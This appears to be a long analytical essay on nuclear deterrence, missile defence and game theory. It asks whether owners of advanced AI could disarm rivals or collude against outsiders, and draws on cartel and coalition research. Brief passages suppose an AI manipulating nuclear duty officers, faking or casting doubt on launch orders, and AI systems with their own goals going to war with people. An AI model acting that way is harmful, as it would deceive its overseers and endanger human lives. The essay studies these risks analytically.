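| Share surviving | Share penetrating defences | Warheads arriving, on average | Chance that at least one arrives |
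|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 120 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 43 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 24 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.8 | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 2.4 | 91% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.5 | 38% |

An attacker who destroyed 99% of the arsenal and intercepted 90% of the rest would still have a 38% chance of losing a city. The last column assumes that each warhead survives independently of the others, which makes retaliation look a little too certain. One submarine may carry dozens of warheads, and an enemy who found it would destroy them all at once.

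A country can double the number of warheads that would reach an attacker in retaliation by doubling its arsenal, or by raising the share that survives a first strike from 10% to 20%. That is why nuclear states spend so much on hiding their weapons. Submarines are the best hiding places so far, and Britain keeps at least one of its four missile submarines at sea at all times. Truck-mounted launchers are easier to find but can move before an attack arrives.

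Missiles in silos are vulnerable to attack. Kristensen and Korda point out in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that one incoming missile with several warheads can destroy missiles in up to ten silos, which puts leaders under pressure to fire theirs first. The United States and Russia therefore keep most of the world's 2,100 to 2,200 high-alert warheads ready to launch at short notice. China seems to be moving towards this posture too. Its satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes.

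Launching on warning saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but it leaves very little time to recognise a false alarm. In 1983, sunlight on clouds triggered a false warning of American missiles from Soviet satellites. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the system was faulty.

The formula also leaves out the people who give the orders. A missile that survives is useless if nobody can tell its crew to fire it, so an attacker might try to kill the leaders or cut their communications. Each British prime minister writes letters to the submarine commanders, to be opened if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on a launch order after the country's leaders were dead.

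### Nine arsenals and no treaty

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda. Armed forces could use about 9,745 of these, and the rest were due to be dismantled. The last column of this table applies the 10%, 80% and 50% from the earlier example to each country's usable warheads.

| State | Usable warheads | Deployed with missiles or at active bases | Arriving in the example |
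|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 176 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 148 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 25 |
| France | 290 | 280 | 12 |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 9 |
| India | 190 | 12 | 8 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 7 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 4 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 2 |

These are estimates. Israel doesn't admit to having nuclear weapons, and Britain and France no longer disclose how many they have.

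The last column treats all nine forces alike, so it overstates how much countries that store their warheads separately from their missiles could retaliate. A surprise attack on the storage sites could destroy most of an arsenal before anyone had loaded it. If China lost every stored warhead but kept all 34 deployed ones, about 14 would reach their targets. Those 14 would still do terrible damage, but the estimate depends on a few submarines and mobile units staying hidden.

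New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and required both to exchange data and accept inspections, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both sides can now deploy more warheads. The United States has loaded only half of the 800 warheads it has for its 400 land-based missiles. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders held a summit in November but announced no concrete agreement to replace the treaty.

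In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects the United States and Russia to deploy more warheads in the coming years. SIPRI also notes that even if China passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many usable warheads as either of them. More warheads would make the United States and Russia even harder to disarm, but the two countries also know less about each other's forces now, and planners who lack information tend to assume the worst.

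### What American missile defence can stop

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that can hit long-range missiles in mid-flight. It built them to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, to allow for misses, it would run out after eleven.

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, which would also put interceptors in orbit. He first put the price at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system with roughly the abilities he asked for would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The CBO had to choose a design itself, and it calls its estimate one illustrative approach (Hussein 2026). Other estimates range from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO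 Says*.

Interceptors in space account for about 70% of the purchase price, or some $700 billion. They would try to hit a missile during the three to five minutes its engines burn, when it is bright, slow and has not yet released decoys. But satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch site to reach the missile. The CBO's design therefore needs about 7,800 satellites to deal with ten missiles launched almost together, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

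That works out at $70 billion for each missile. Each Sentinel, a new American missile that is running 81% over its original budget, costs a few hundred million dollars. China has already loaded far more than ten missiles into its new silos. The system might stop a North Korean attack, but the CBO says it "would not be an impenetrable shield" against a large Russian or Chinese one.

None of the interceptors are in orbit yet. The US Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to prototypes from 12 companies and hopes to hold a first test in 2028. China may be ahead. The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* reports that a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile in October 2026. Nobody outside China seems to know whether the projectile hit, and even a successful test would leave China far from having a working shield.

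### Could AI take the second strike away?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. He expects it to compress decades of military research into a few years. In his view, better sensors could find the quietest submarines and every mobile launcher, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces from inside the rival's territory, and interceptors could stop any remaining missiles. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), also take seriously the possibility that AGI will suddenly produce decisive "wonder weapons".

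History gives this view some support, because second-strike forces were sometimes less secure than the theory assumed, even without AI. Austin Long and Brendan Green showed in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American forces tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles much better during the Cold War than most people realised. Missiles have also become far more accurate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated in 2017 that an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo had risen from about 9% in 1985 to about 80%.

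Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not change the basic situation. A disarming strike requires thousands of steps to go right at once, and no one can rehearse it against a real enemy. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a 99.9% chance for each launcher, it rises to about 90%. The attacker would not know which figure was right until after the attack. A very intelligent machine would not know either, because finding out would require tests that nobody can run.

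A country under threat can also make its weapons harder to find. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, whose *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that decoys and other deception could make it computationally impossible to combine sensor readings into a reliable picture of where the weapons are. No amount of intelligence can predict where a commander will send his launchers if he decides by flipping a coin. If submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, the three largest nuclear powers could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships.

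A Ukrainian attack in 2025 provides some evidence for both sides of the debate. Ukraine smuggled cheap drones deep into Russia and damaged several bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia's fleet of these bombers fell from about 67 to about 60 that year. Ukraine showed that a weaker country could hit part of a nuclear force with drones anyone can buy. But the bombers were parked in the open, most of the fleet survived, and Russia spread it over more airfields.

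Fearon makes a strong case that an owner could not be confident of succeeding with a disarming attack soon after building AGI. The argument is weaker in three respects.

He says that even a state without AGI has many countermeasures. But a state can only counter a threat it knows about. John Walker, an American sailor who spied for the Soviet Union from 1967 to 1985, helped it learn how easily American submarines could follow its own, and it then built quieter ones. Pakistan might have no such spy inside an AI laboratory, and could go on trusting launchers that an AI owner had been tracking for years.

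He also discusses a disarming strike and missile defence mostly one at a time, and finds that neither could be perfect, but neither would have to be if an owner had both. In the earlier table, two or three warheads get through average defences after an attack that destroys 99% of the weapons, and about five get through defences that stop 90% after an attack that destroys 90%. If an owner combined the 99% attack with the 90% defences, an average of half a warhead would get through. An interceptor system sized for ten missiles is useless against hundreds, but could be very useful against the few left after a surprise attack.

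Finally, Fearon argues that a huge economy gives a state no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent, because wealth can't make an invasion safe. This may change if intercepting missiles becomes much cheaper. At today's prices, an attacker can add missiles for far less than a defender spends adding interceptors. If robots made satellites for a hundredth of the price, the defender's cost would fall from $70 billion to $700 million per missile, which an owner with a vastly larger economy than its victim's could easily afford. Another owner could respond by using its own robots to build more missiles, but most outsiders could not.

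Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without ballistic missiles. Russia probably developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, and the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, partly because it feared American defences. Russia says the Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in a test in October 2025. Fearon expects that near-perfect missile defence would push others towards unmanned submarines or weapons hidden in advance. An owner would have to stop all of these, and could never be sure there were no others.

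### Attacks on the systems that give the orders

A cyberattack looks attractive because it might disable every missile at once. It could corrupt the warning system, block the launch order or damage the missiles, as the Stuxnet program damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010.

Fearon replies that cutting communications would usually disable a nuclear force only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers repaired the damage. States can also keep nuclear systems off outside networks and use codes printed on paper. British submarines carry sealed letters of instruction, so their commanders don't need a working computer in London.

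These precautions against a very clever enemy would also make an accidental war more likely. If commanders can fire without a fresh order from the capital, they are harder to stop with a cyberattack, but also harder for their own government to stop if it discovers a false alarm.

AI already helps run parts of several countries' nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda report that its main uses are thought to be maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and that it probably has no role in launch decisions. Secrecy makes this hard to check. This uncertainty should especially worry outsiders, because the United States and China both want to export their AI. A country that let an owner's software into its warning or communication systems would give that owner a way to interfere with them.

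An air gap doesn't protect against an AI that can manipulate the officers on duty. Fearon considers machines that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, and says he doesn't know what anyone could do about them. He adds that a country in that position would have bigger problems than its nuclear weapons. He is right, but an AI could be dangerous here without controlling minds. It might only need to fake an order convincingly, or raise enough doubt about a real one to delay it for an hour.

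As Karl Mueller warned, a false belief about a rival's AI could also start a war. Fearon considers a planned disarming strike unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will fire first. Even an exaggerated claim about submarine-hunting AI could make such a crisis worse.

### Who could punish a joint attack

A country's power to retaliate depends little on its AI, as Russia shows. If only 1% of Russia's usable warheads survived an attack, 80% of those worked, and 10% of the working ones got through defenses, three or four would still reach their targets. An American-Chinese partnership that wanted to exclude Russia would have to take this into account, however far Russia trailed in AI. Owners who can't disarm one another also have a reason to reach an agreement.

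The six nuclear-armed outsiders have 1,025 usable warheads between them, about a tenth of the world's total. A coalition that attacked all six would have to disarm every one of them. If each had only a 20% chance of landing a warhead, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%.

This calculation assumes that the six forces would fail independently. A method of finding submarines that worked against France would probably work against Britain too, so the true figure could be a good deal lower. But it would have to be far lower before an attack made sense for owners who could instead support everyone else for 0.7% of their output. If any successful retaliation would ruin them, they would have to keep the risk from each force below about 0.12% to keep the total risk of ruin below 0.7%.

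The six could not threaten all the conspirators equally, so the conspirators would run very different risks from the same attack. British and French submarines can reach any of them. North Korea's largest missiles can probably reach the United States, though it has never flown one along a normal path to full range. India can hit targets throughout China but not in the United States. Israel could probably reach Moscow, and Pakistan could reach western China but not Beijing.

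Britain is in a particularly awkward position because its submarines carry American Trident missiles, which come from a shared stock and are maintained at American facilities. If the United States turned against it, Britain could still fire the missiles it had, but they would become less dependable over time. Kristensen and Korda report serious concern in Britain in 2025 about whether it could rely on the partnership. An American owner would find it harder to weaken France in this way, because France builds its own missiles.

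Deterrence also depends on what the attacker values. Nuclear planners have usually assumed that a government will do almost anything to avoid losing its cities. An owner who no longer needed workers or voters might care much less about losing cities, especially if protected by a good bunker. Such an owner would still need data centres, power stations and chip factories, which take years to replace. Two dozen warheads could destroy a great deal of the world's advanced computing power. Countries that want to deter AI owners may therefore come to target these facilities.

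### What nuclear weapons leave unprotected

About 54% of the world's people live in countries with no nuclear weapons. Another 23% live in the six nuclear-armed states that would be outsiders. The remaining 23% live in the United States, China and Russia, whose weapons protect them from foreigners but not from their own governments.

Many countries without nuclear weapons rely on an ally's promise to use its own to defend them. The United States has made such promises to its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia. People have always doubted them. Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy in 1961 whether America would trade New York for Paris, and France built its own force partly because he didn't believe it would. An American promise wouldn't protect these countries if the United States had joined the attack on them. The 100 to 120 American nuclear bombs in Europe wouldn't help either,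 since American forces keep custody of them.

European governments have begun to prepare for an unreliable America, out of concern about Russia rather than AI. In July 2025 Britain and France signed the Northwood Declaration, which allows them to coordinate their nuclear forces and states that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. In March 2026 Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads and said several other European states wanted to take part in nuclear cooperation, according to SIPRI. If Britain and France kept their promise, they would protect several hundred million people in countries without nuclear weapons.

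Pakistan signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia in September 2025, and its defence minister suggested that Pakistan's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis. He also reportedly said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar". Almost nobody has made even such a vague offer to Brazil, Nigeria or Indonesia.

Other outsiders could try to build their own bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids this for nearly all of them, though its last three review conferences ended without an agreed final document. To have a second strike, a country also needs nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, and these can take decades to develop. India started its nuclear submarine project in the 1980s and commissioned its first missile submarine in 2016. A country that began after the owners had AGI would probably be too late, and the owners would have a strong reason to stop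 it.

Fearon expects AGI's most dangerous effect on national security to be that it might help small groups make other terrible weapons. Those weapons could make outsiders riskier to attack. But a terrorist group is a poor substitute for a second strike because it can't credibly promise to hold back. Owners who feared such groups would also have a new motive to watch or disarm everybody.

Even strong nuclear states can't use their weapons to prevent every kind of harm. In May 2025 India bombed Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and Pakistan fought back without using nuclear weapons. Russia has the world's largest usable arsenal, yet since 2022 Western countries have refused to sell it advanced chips. A threat to destroy Amsterdam over an export licence would not have been believable, because a nuclear war would have hurt Russia far more than the shortage of chips.

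AI owners could exclude outsiders in steps of about that size. If they reduced outsiders' income by 2% a year, outsiders would lose about half of it in 35 years, but no government would start a nuclear war over one year's cut. In Fearon's auction, the side with more at stake can bid higher, and slow exclusion keeps the stakes low at every step. Nuclear weapons would protect outsiders from owners who tried to take all their land at once, but would do little to stop owners from buying it one farm at a time.

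Retaliation also requires a known culprit. Satellites can trace a missile to its launch site, but a government facing an epidemic or a failed power grid might never learn whether anyone had caused it. Fearon thinks fear of retaliation and the difficulty of protecting their own people from the disease have helped to stop states from using biological weapons. He doubts that anyone could easily design a disease that infected only chosen populations, though he doesn't rule it out. Owners who attacked with a disease would be gambling that it wouldn't infect them and that no nuclear-armed victim would guess who was responsible.

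Nuclear weapons do not protect people from their own rulers. China has detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs since 2017, and Western governments responded with criticism and sanctions. North Korea runs large prison camps, and its nuclear weapons help deter foreign armies from freeing the prisoners. An American, Chinese or Russian owner that used its machines against its own citizens could expect protests from abroad, but its nuclear arsenal would deter other countries from doing more.

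## Why an agreement among owners would be hard to keep

American, Chinese and Russian owners who could not safely attack one another might decide to divide the world between them. No court would enforce such a deal, and an owner whose partner broke it could hardly complain in public. The agreement would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it. Price-fixing companies make agreements of this kind, and some last for decades. AI owners would probably find such an agreement harder to keep, because an owner who successfully betrayed the others could win everything and their relative power could change very quickly.

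### How the threat of losing a partner can keep rivals honest

Two people who play the prisoner's dilemma only once will both betray each other. If they play it repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating with a partner who cheats. The economist James Friedman worked out in 1971 when such threats are enough to sustain cooperation, and *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) uses the same reasoning to explain how companies keep prices high.

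Suppose two owners agree to keep advanced chips away from everyone else, and each earns *c* a year while both comply. An owner who cheats, perhaps by secretly selling chips to a rich outsider, earns *d* in the year it cheats. Its partner then stops cooperating for good, and from then on each earns only *p* a year. The discount factor δ measures how much an owner cares about the future. If δ is 0.9, the owner values a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff now. Complying forever is then worth c/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth d + δp/(1 − δ), so complying is at least as good if

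δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

If *c* is 10, *d* is 15 and *p* is 4, the right-hand side is 5/11, or about 0.45. An owner would cheat only if it valued a payoff next year at less than about 45% of the same payoff this year. Few governments or companies are that impatient, though a president with a year left in office might be.

An owner that expects the agreement to end soon whatever anyone does has less to lose by cheating. Suppose it values next year's gains at 90% of this year's and sees a 50% chance that a breakthrough will have ended the agreement by then. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, just below the 5/11 (about 0.455) needed to make compliance worthwhile. A known end date is worse. If both owners know the agreement will end in 2040, neither has anything to lose by cheating that year, so both will. That removes the reason to comply in 2039, and so on back to the present.

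Cheating also becomes more attractive as the number of partners grows. Levenstein and Suslow describe *n* equal companies sharing a monopoly profit, any of which can undercut the others and take the whole profit for one period before prices collapse. Each company gets 1/*n* of the profit by complying, so the agreement holds only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. That minimum is 0.5 for two companies, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. This supports the assumption that a few owners would find it easier to agree than many would.

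Owners could also punish one another by mistake. Edward Green and Robert Porter pointed out in 1984 that a company whose sales fall often can't tell whether a partner has secretly cut its price or customers are simply buying less. If it never responded, partners could cheat without being punished, so it must sometimes start a price war when nobody has cheated. AI owners would have the same problem whenever a training run failed, since the cause might be sabotage or an ordinary bug. If each of three honest owners had a 5% chance every year of looking like a cheat, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years would be 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. Companies usually survive price wars, but a false alarm among owners armed with AGI could start an actual war that they might not survive.

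Companies that collude successfully try to avoid this by watching one another. Levenstein and Suslow found that they set up joint sales agencies, or report their figures to each other or to a third party. (AI might make such checks much easier, which is a question in its own right.)

The mathematics of repeated games also applies whatever the owners agree on. The 10 in the example could be each owner's income from denying chips to outsiders, or its income under a treaty that shared AI with everyone. Patient owners could keep either agreement, so repeated dealings make collusion possible but no more likely than a decent settlement.

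### When one betrayal can win for good

The threat of punishment does nothing to deter an owner who expects that nobody will be left to punish it. Suppose three owners share control of the world equally, so that each holds 33 out of 100. One of them considers a surprise attack on the other two. If it succeeds, it holds all 100 from then on, and if it fails, it loses everything. With a chance *q* of success, the attack is worth 100q on average, compared with 33 for staying loyal. Betrayal therefore pays if

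100q > 33, or q > 1/3.

A founder who cares about the next thousand years has as much reason to betray as one who cares about the next ten. Over the whole future, loyalty is worth 33/(1 − δ) and betrayal is worth 100q/(1 − δ), so the discount factor δ cancels out when the two are compared.

Retaliation changes the result a great deal. Suppose a failed attack costs the attacker 200 on top of its share, because the survivors destroy its cities and kill its leaders. The attack is then worth 100q − 200(1 − q), and it beats 33 only if *q* is above about 78%. More generally, if an owner's share is *s* and failure costs it an extra *K*, betrayal pays if

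q > (s + K)/(100 + K).

The table gives the chance of success above which betrayal pays, for different numbers of equal owners.

| Owners | Failure costs nothing extra | Failure costs 50 | Failure costs 200 | Failure costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% | 78% | 94% |
| 5 | 20% | 47% | 73% | 93% |

Because nuclear weapons deter owners from attacking one another, they also make it safer for owners to collude against everyone else. A treaty that made American, Chinese and Russian missiles harder to destroy would reduce the danger of nuclear war, but it would also remove one of the main reasons these owners have to distrust each other as conspirators.

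How well the threat of retaliation would hold the partners together depends on technical facts that none of them could check. An owner who betrayed the others would have to disarm both partners at once. If they had 200 launchers between them, a 99% chance of destroying each launcher would give the owner only about a 13% chance of destroying them all. A 99.9% chance for each would raise this to about 82%, which is enough to make betrayal worthwhile even if failure means a loss of 200. Each owner would have to trust that no partner's AI had improved from 99% to 99.9%, and that no partner wrongly believed its AI had.

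A large advantage from striking first could make any division of power unstable. If three owners shared power worth 100, and each had a 40% chance of taking all of it by attacking first, each would demand at least 40 to keep to the agreement. Those demands add up to 120, so no division could satisfy all three. But if a failed attack meant a loss of 200, attacking would be worth 40 − 120 = −80 on average, and each owner would prefer even a tiny share.

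These sums treat 100 as three times as good as 33, which is wrong for most people. Someone who owns a third of an economy that has grown enormously has very little use for the rest. If an owner considered total control only 10% better than its present share, it would need a 91% chance of success to justify gambling that share, even without retaliation. Greed is therefore a fairly weak reason for an owner to betray its partners.

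Fear is a much stronger reason to attack. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a partner will betray it and leave it with nothing. If the whole world is worth 100, staying loyal is then worth about 17 instead of 33, and attacking is the better choice if it has more than a 17% chance of success. Each owner may suspect that its partners are making the same calculation, so three people who would all be content with a third of the world could still attack one another.

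### Partners who turn on one another

Some owners could also combine against a partner. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this danger by asking which groups can rule when nobody can make a binding promise.

In the model, each person has a fixed amount of power that everyone knows. Under majority rule, a group can eliminate everyone else if it has more than half the power of those still in the game. People who are eliminated get nothing and can never return. The ruling group divides everything in proportion to its members' power, so each member would rather rule with weak partners than with strong ones. People also think ahead and won't join a group that would later eliminate them.

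A group is stable if no smaller stable group within it is strong enough to eliminate the rest. One person alone is stable, but two people of unequal power are not, because the stronger has more than half of their combined power and will eliminate the weaker. Three people can be stable because if two of them eliminated the third, the stronger of the two would then eliminate the other.

If three owners have power 3, 4 and 5, any two of them could eliminate the third, since even 3 and 4 together outweigh 5. But the weaker member of any such pair would refuse to join, because it foresees that its stronger partner would eliminate it next. No owner has more than half of the total power of 12, so none can act alone either, and the three stay together.

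If we add an outsider with power 10, the total becomes 22, so a group needs more than 11 to win. The three owners have 12 between them and can eliminate the outsider, although it is at least twice as strong as each of them. The outsider can't save itself by offering one or two owners a better deal, because none of them can safely take its side. Any two owners have at most 9 between them, so the outsider could eliminate them once the third was gone.

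The owners' coalition depends on their relative strength. If the owner with power 5 grows to 8, it outweighs its two partners, who have 7 between them. The total is now 25, so a winning group needs more than 12.5. No single party has that much, and every pair is unstable because its members are unequal, so that leaves the groups of three.

| Group | Combined power | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 8 | 15 | No, because 8 is more than 3 + 4 |
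| 3, 4 and 10 | 17 | No, because 10 is more than 3 + 4 |
| 3, 8 and 10 | 21 | Yes |
| 4, 8 and 10 | 22 | Yes |

All four groups are strong enough to win, but only two are stable. The owners with power 8 and 10 are in both, and they prefer the weaker third partner because it leaves more for them. The predicted coalition is therefore 3, 8 and 10. The former victim is now one of the rulers, and the owner with power 4 has lost everything, although its own strength never changed.

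Growing has also reduced the owner's share of the total, from 5/12 (42%) to 8/21 (38%). An owner in this position would have reason to limit its growth or hide it. The original coalition becomes unstable once the growing owner's power passes 7. If that owner's power grew 30% a year and no one else's changed, this would take about 15 months.

A much weaker outsider can also upset the owners' plans. Suppose the outsider has power 2 instead of 10, and the owners again have 3, 4 and 5. The outsider and the two weaker owners together have 9, enough to eliminate the strongest owner, and no member of that group outweighs the other two. The owner with power 4 would get 4/9 of everything in this group, compared with 4/12 in a coalition of the three owners. The predicted coalition is therefore the outsider and the two weaker owners. But if the outsider's power is below 1, it is too weak to help the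 owner with power 3 resist the owner with power 4, and the three owners exclude it. A modest amount of power might therefore protect outsiders, but they would need to have it before the owners reached an agreement.

When everyone's power is roughly equal, the stable groups have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, with each size one more than twice the last. Five equal owners would not be stable because any three could safely eliminate the other two. In a group of seven, three members no longer have a majority, and groups of four, five or six do but are unstable. Adding a member can therefore make a conspiracy stronger or weaker, and a conspirator who miscounts the members could also be eliminated.

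The United States has a larger economy than China and Russia combined, and most of the known computing power. Russia has slightly more usable warheads than the United States and China combined. By each of these measures, one country outweighs the other two together, so if this model applies to real countries, a pact among all three would be unstable.

The warhead count also shows why the model should not be taken literally. An 80-warhead lead would not let Russia eliminate the United States and China. The model assumes that the stronger side always wins and loses nothing by fighting. Nuclear retaliation breaks that assumption, so it could hold together a coalition that the model rules out. The model is more useful for a future in which owners can disarm one another, or for rival factions within one country competing for control of the same machines.

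Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin make two other assumptions that matter for AI. The first is that each party's power is known, but an owner might conceal its best system. The second is that the winners don't take over the loser's power. If the owner with power 5 seized all the data centres of the owner with power 10, it would have power 15 and could easily eliminate its partners. The partners would foresee this and insist on dividing the machines at once or destroying them. Attacking poor outsiders with no data centres would cause fewer quarrels of this kind, so it would be safer than attacking a rival owner.

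### Why a growing owner's promises are worth little

Rivals who expect to fight can usually both do better by making a deal. Suppose two owners have equal chances of winning a war over something worth 100, and the war would destroy 20 of it. Each can expect 40 on average from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that wars happen anyway mainly because rivals may misjudge each other's strength while having reasons to bluff about it, or because they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

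Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this reasoning to a war between people and AI systems with goals of their own. Much of his argument also applies to rival human owners. He points out that AI capabilities are very hard to measure and that such a war would involve new kinds of weapons. In the example above, if each owner believed it had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 56 from fighting, and no division of 100 could give both that much.

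Goldstein also worries that people and AI systems would lack focal points, which are obvious limits that enemies can agree on, such as a border or a ban on attacking cities. This would be less of a problem for human owners, who all have cities and borders and a long history of fighting over them. But they would also have to divide things that have no traditional borders, such as computing power or mines on the Moon, and might disagree about what was fair.

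Rapid changes in strength are the most serious threat to an agreement. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, fast shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is. The side gaining strength can't credibly promise to treat the other fairly later, and a ruler who buys off a rebellion has the same commitment problem.

Suppose a declining owner has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but will have only a 20% chance from next year on. War would again destroy 20% of everything, leaving the winner 80 a year. Both owners have a discount factor of 0.9, so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. Fighting now gives the declining owner an expected 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year, worth 560 today.

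If the declining owner waits, the rising owner will have no reason to offer it more than the 0.2 × 80 = 16 a year it could expect from fighting later. That income, starting next year, is worth 0.9 × 160 = 144 today. Even if the rising owner handed over all of this year's 100 as a bribe, waiting would be worth only 244, so the declining owner attacks. Yet both would be better off if the rising owner could commit itself to paying 60 a year. Those payments would be worth 600 to the declining owner and would leave the rising owner with 40 a year, instead of the 24 it can expect from war.

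A slower shift can make a deal possible. The table shows how much of this year's 100 the rising owner would have to give up to prevent an attack.

| Declining owner's chance of winning next year | Payment needed this year |
|---|---|
| 68% | 70 |
| 66% | 85 |
| 64% | 99 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 20% | 416 |

With these numbers, peace is possible if the declining owner's chances fall by at most six points in a year. A faster fall leads to war because the rising owner has only 100 to give. An AI owner whose research suddenly accelerated might shift the odds by more than six points in a month. Goldstein expects such sudden shifts because AI systems can gain new abilities in jumps and might also improve themselves.

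Patience makes this problem worse. A very impatient declining owner would take the bribe and ignore the future, but in the first example in the table's bottom row, the owner attacks if its discount factor is above about 0.52. The patient owners who would be best at keeping an ordinary price-fixing agreement would therefore be the most dangerous partners when power was shifting quickly.

The rising owner could try to hand over something that lasts, such as chips or data centres, so that its rival remained strong enough to enforce the deal. It could also agree to grow more slowly. Goldstein recommends a limit on improvements in AI capabilities to reduce the risk of war between people and AI, and a similar limit would help rival owners keep an agreement. But each owner would have to give up much of the growth that made AGI worth owning, and be confident that the others had done the same.

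The threat of nuclear war would again make a deal easier. If war destroyed 95% of everything instead of 20%, the declining owner could expect only 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 a year from fighting now, and 1 a year from fighting later. The rising owner could then prevent an attack by giving up 26 this year, even if its rival's chance of winning fell from 70% to 20%. Owners who feared mutual destruction could therefore keep an agreement through changes in power that would otherwise break it, though the declining owner would get a steadily worse deal.

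### How long real cartels last

Price-fixing cartels are the best-documented agreements that rivals have kept at other people's expense without courts to enforce them. Many have proved much more durable than George Stigler expected in 1964, when he argued that the temptation to cheat would regularly destroy them.

Levenstein and Suslow reviewed studies of cartels from the nineteenth century onwards and found an average life of about five years. Many cartels fell apart within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few went on for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted about a hundred years before it first broke down. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990 because one major producer refused to raise its prices.

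A later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted at least seven. About a third of those that lasted more than five years also lasted more than ten. Most of the cartels had few members, with an average of 7.4, and they were usually in industries where four companies made most of the sales.

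Of the 79 cartels whose end Levenstein and Suslow could explain, only six broke up mainly because of cheating. Those six lasted an average of 7.7 years. Cheating went on in many others, but the members tolerated it or punished it lightly. In the earlier review, the most common causes of failure were newcomers to the industry and quarrels over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed.

Newcomers destroyed the vitamin B6 cartel. Chinese producers' share of the world market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up the following year. For AI owners, the equivalent would be newcomers who built their own AGI, or who obtained a copy and enough chips to run it. Slightly more than a third of the convicted cartels took steps to keep competitors out, for instance by refusing to license technology or by buying up new firms. AI owners who wanted their agreement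 to last would probably have to do the same on a much larger scale, so controls on chips and open models could be an early warning sign for outsiders.

Quarrels over terms ended a candle wax cartel. Its members met in Hamburg in February 2005 and could not agree on prices. The next month one of them, Shell, reported the cartel to the European Commission in return for leniency. AI owners might have to renegotiate much more often than wax producers, because a single new model could change what each owner can demand.

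About a third of the 81 cartels had rules for compensating a member whose sales turned out lower than agreed, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Troubled cartels may simply have more occasion to punish, so this doesn't prove that punishment destroys them. But the findings suggest that compensation is more useful in practice than the grim threats in the theory. Owners of AGI could also compensate each other for small surprises, but a partner who gained the power to rule alone would have no need to compensate anyone.

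The evidence is mixed on whether cartels last longer when their members put more value on future profits. *Price Fixing Hits Home*, an analysis of more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that they broke up more often when real interest rates were high, presumably because future profits were then worth less. Levenstein and Suslow found no such effect among the international cartels, but they did find that a cartel was less stable when a member was close to bankruptcy. Some AI companies have promised to spend many times their present revenue on computing power, so a fall in demand could bring them close to bankruptcy and make them unreliable partners.

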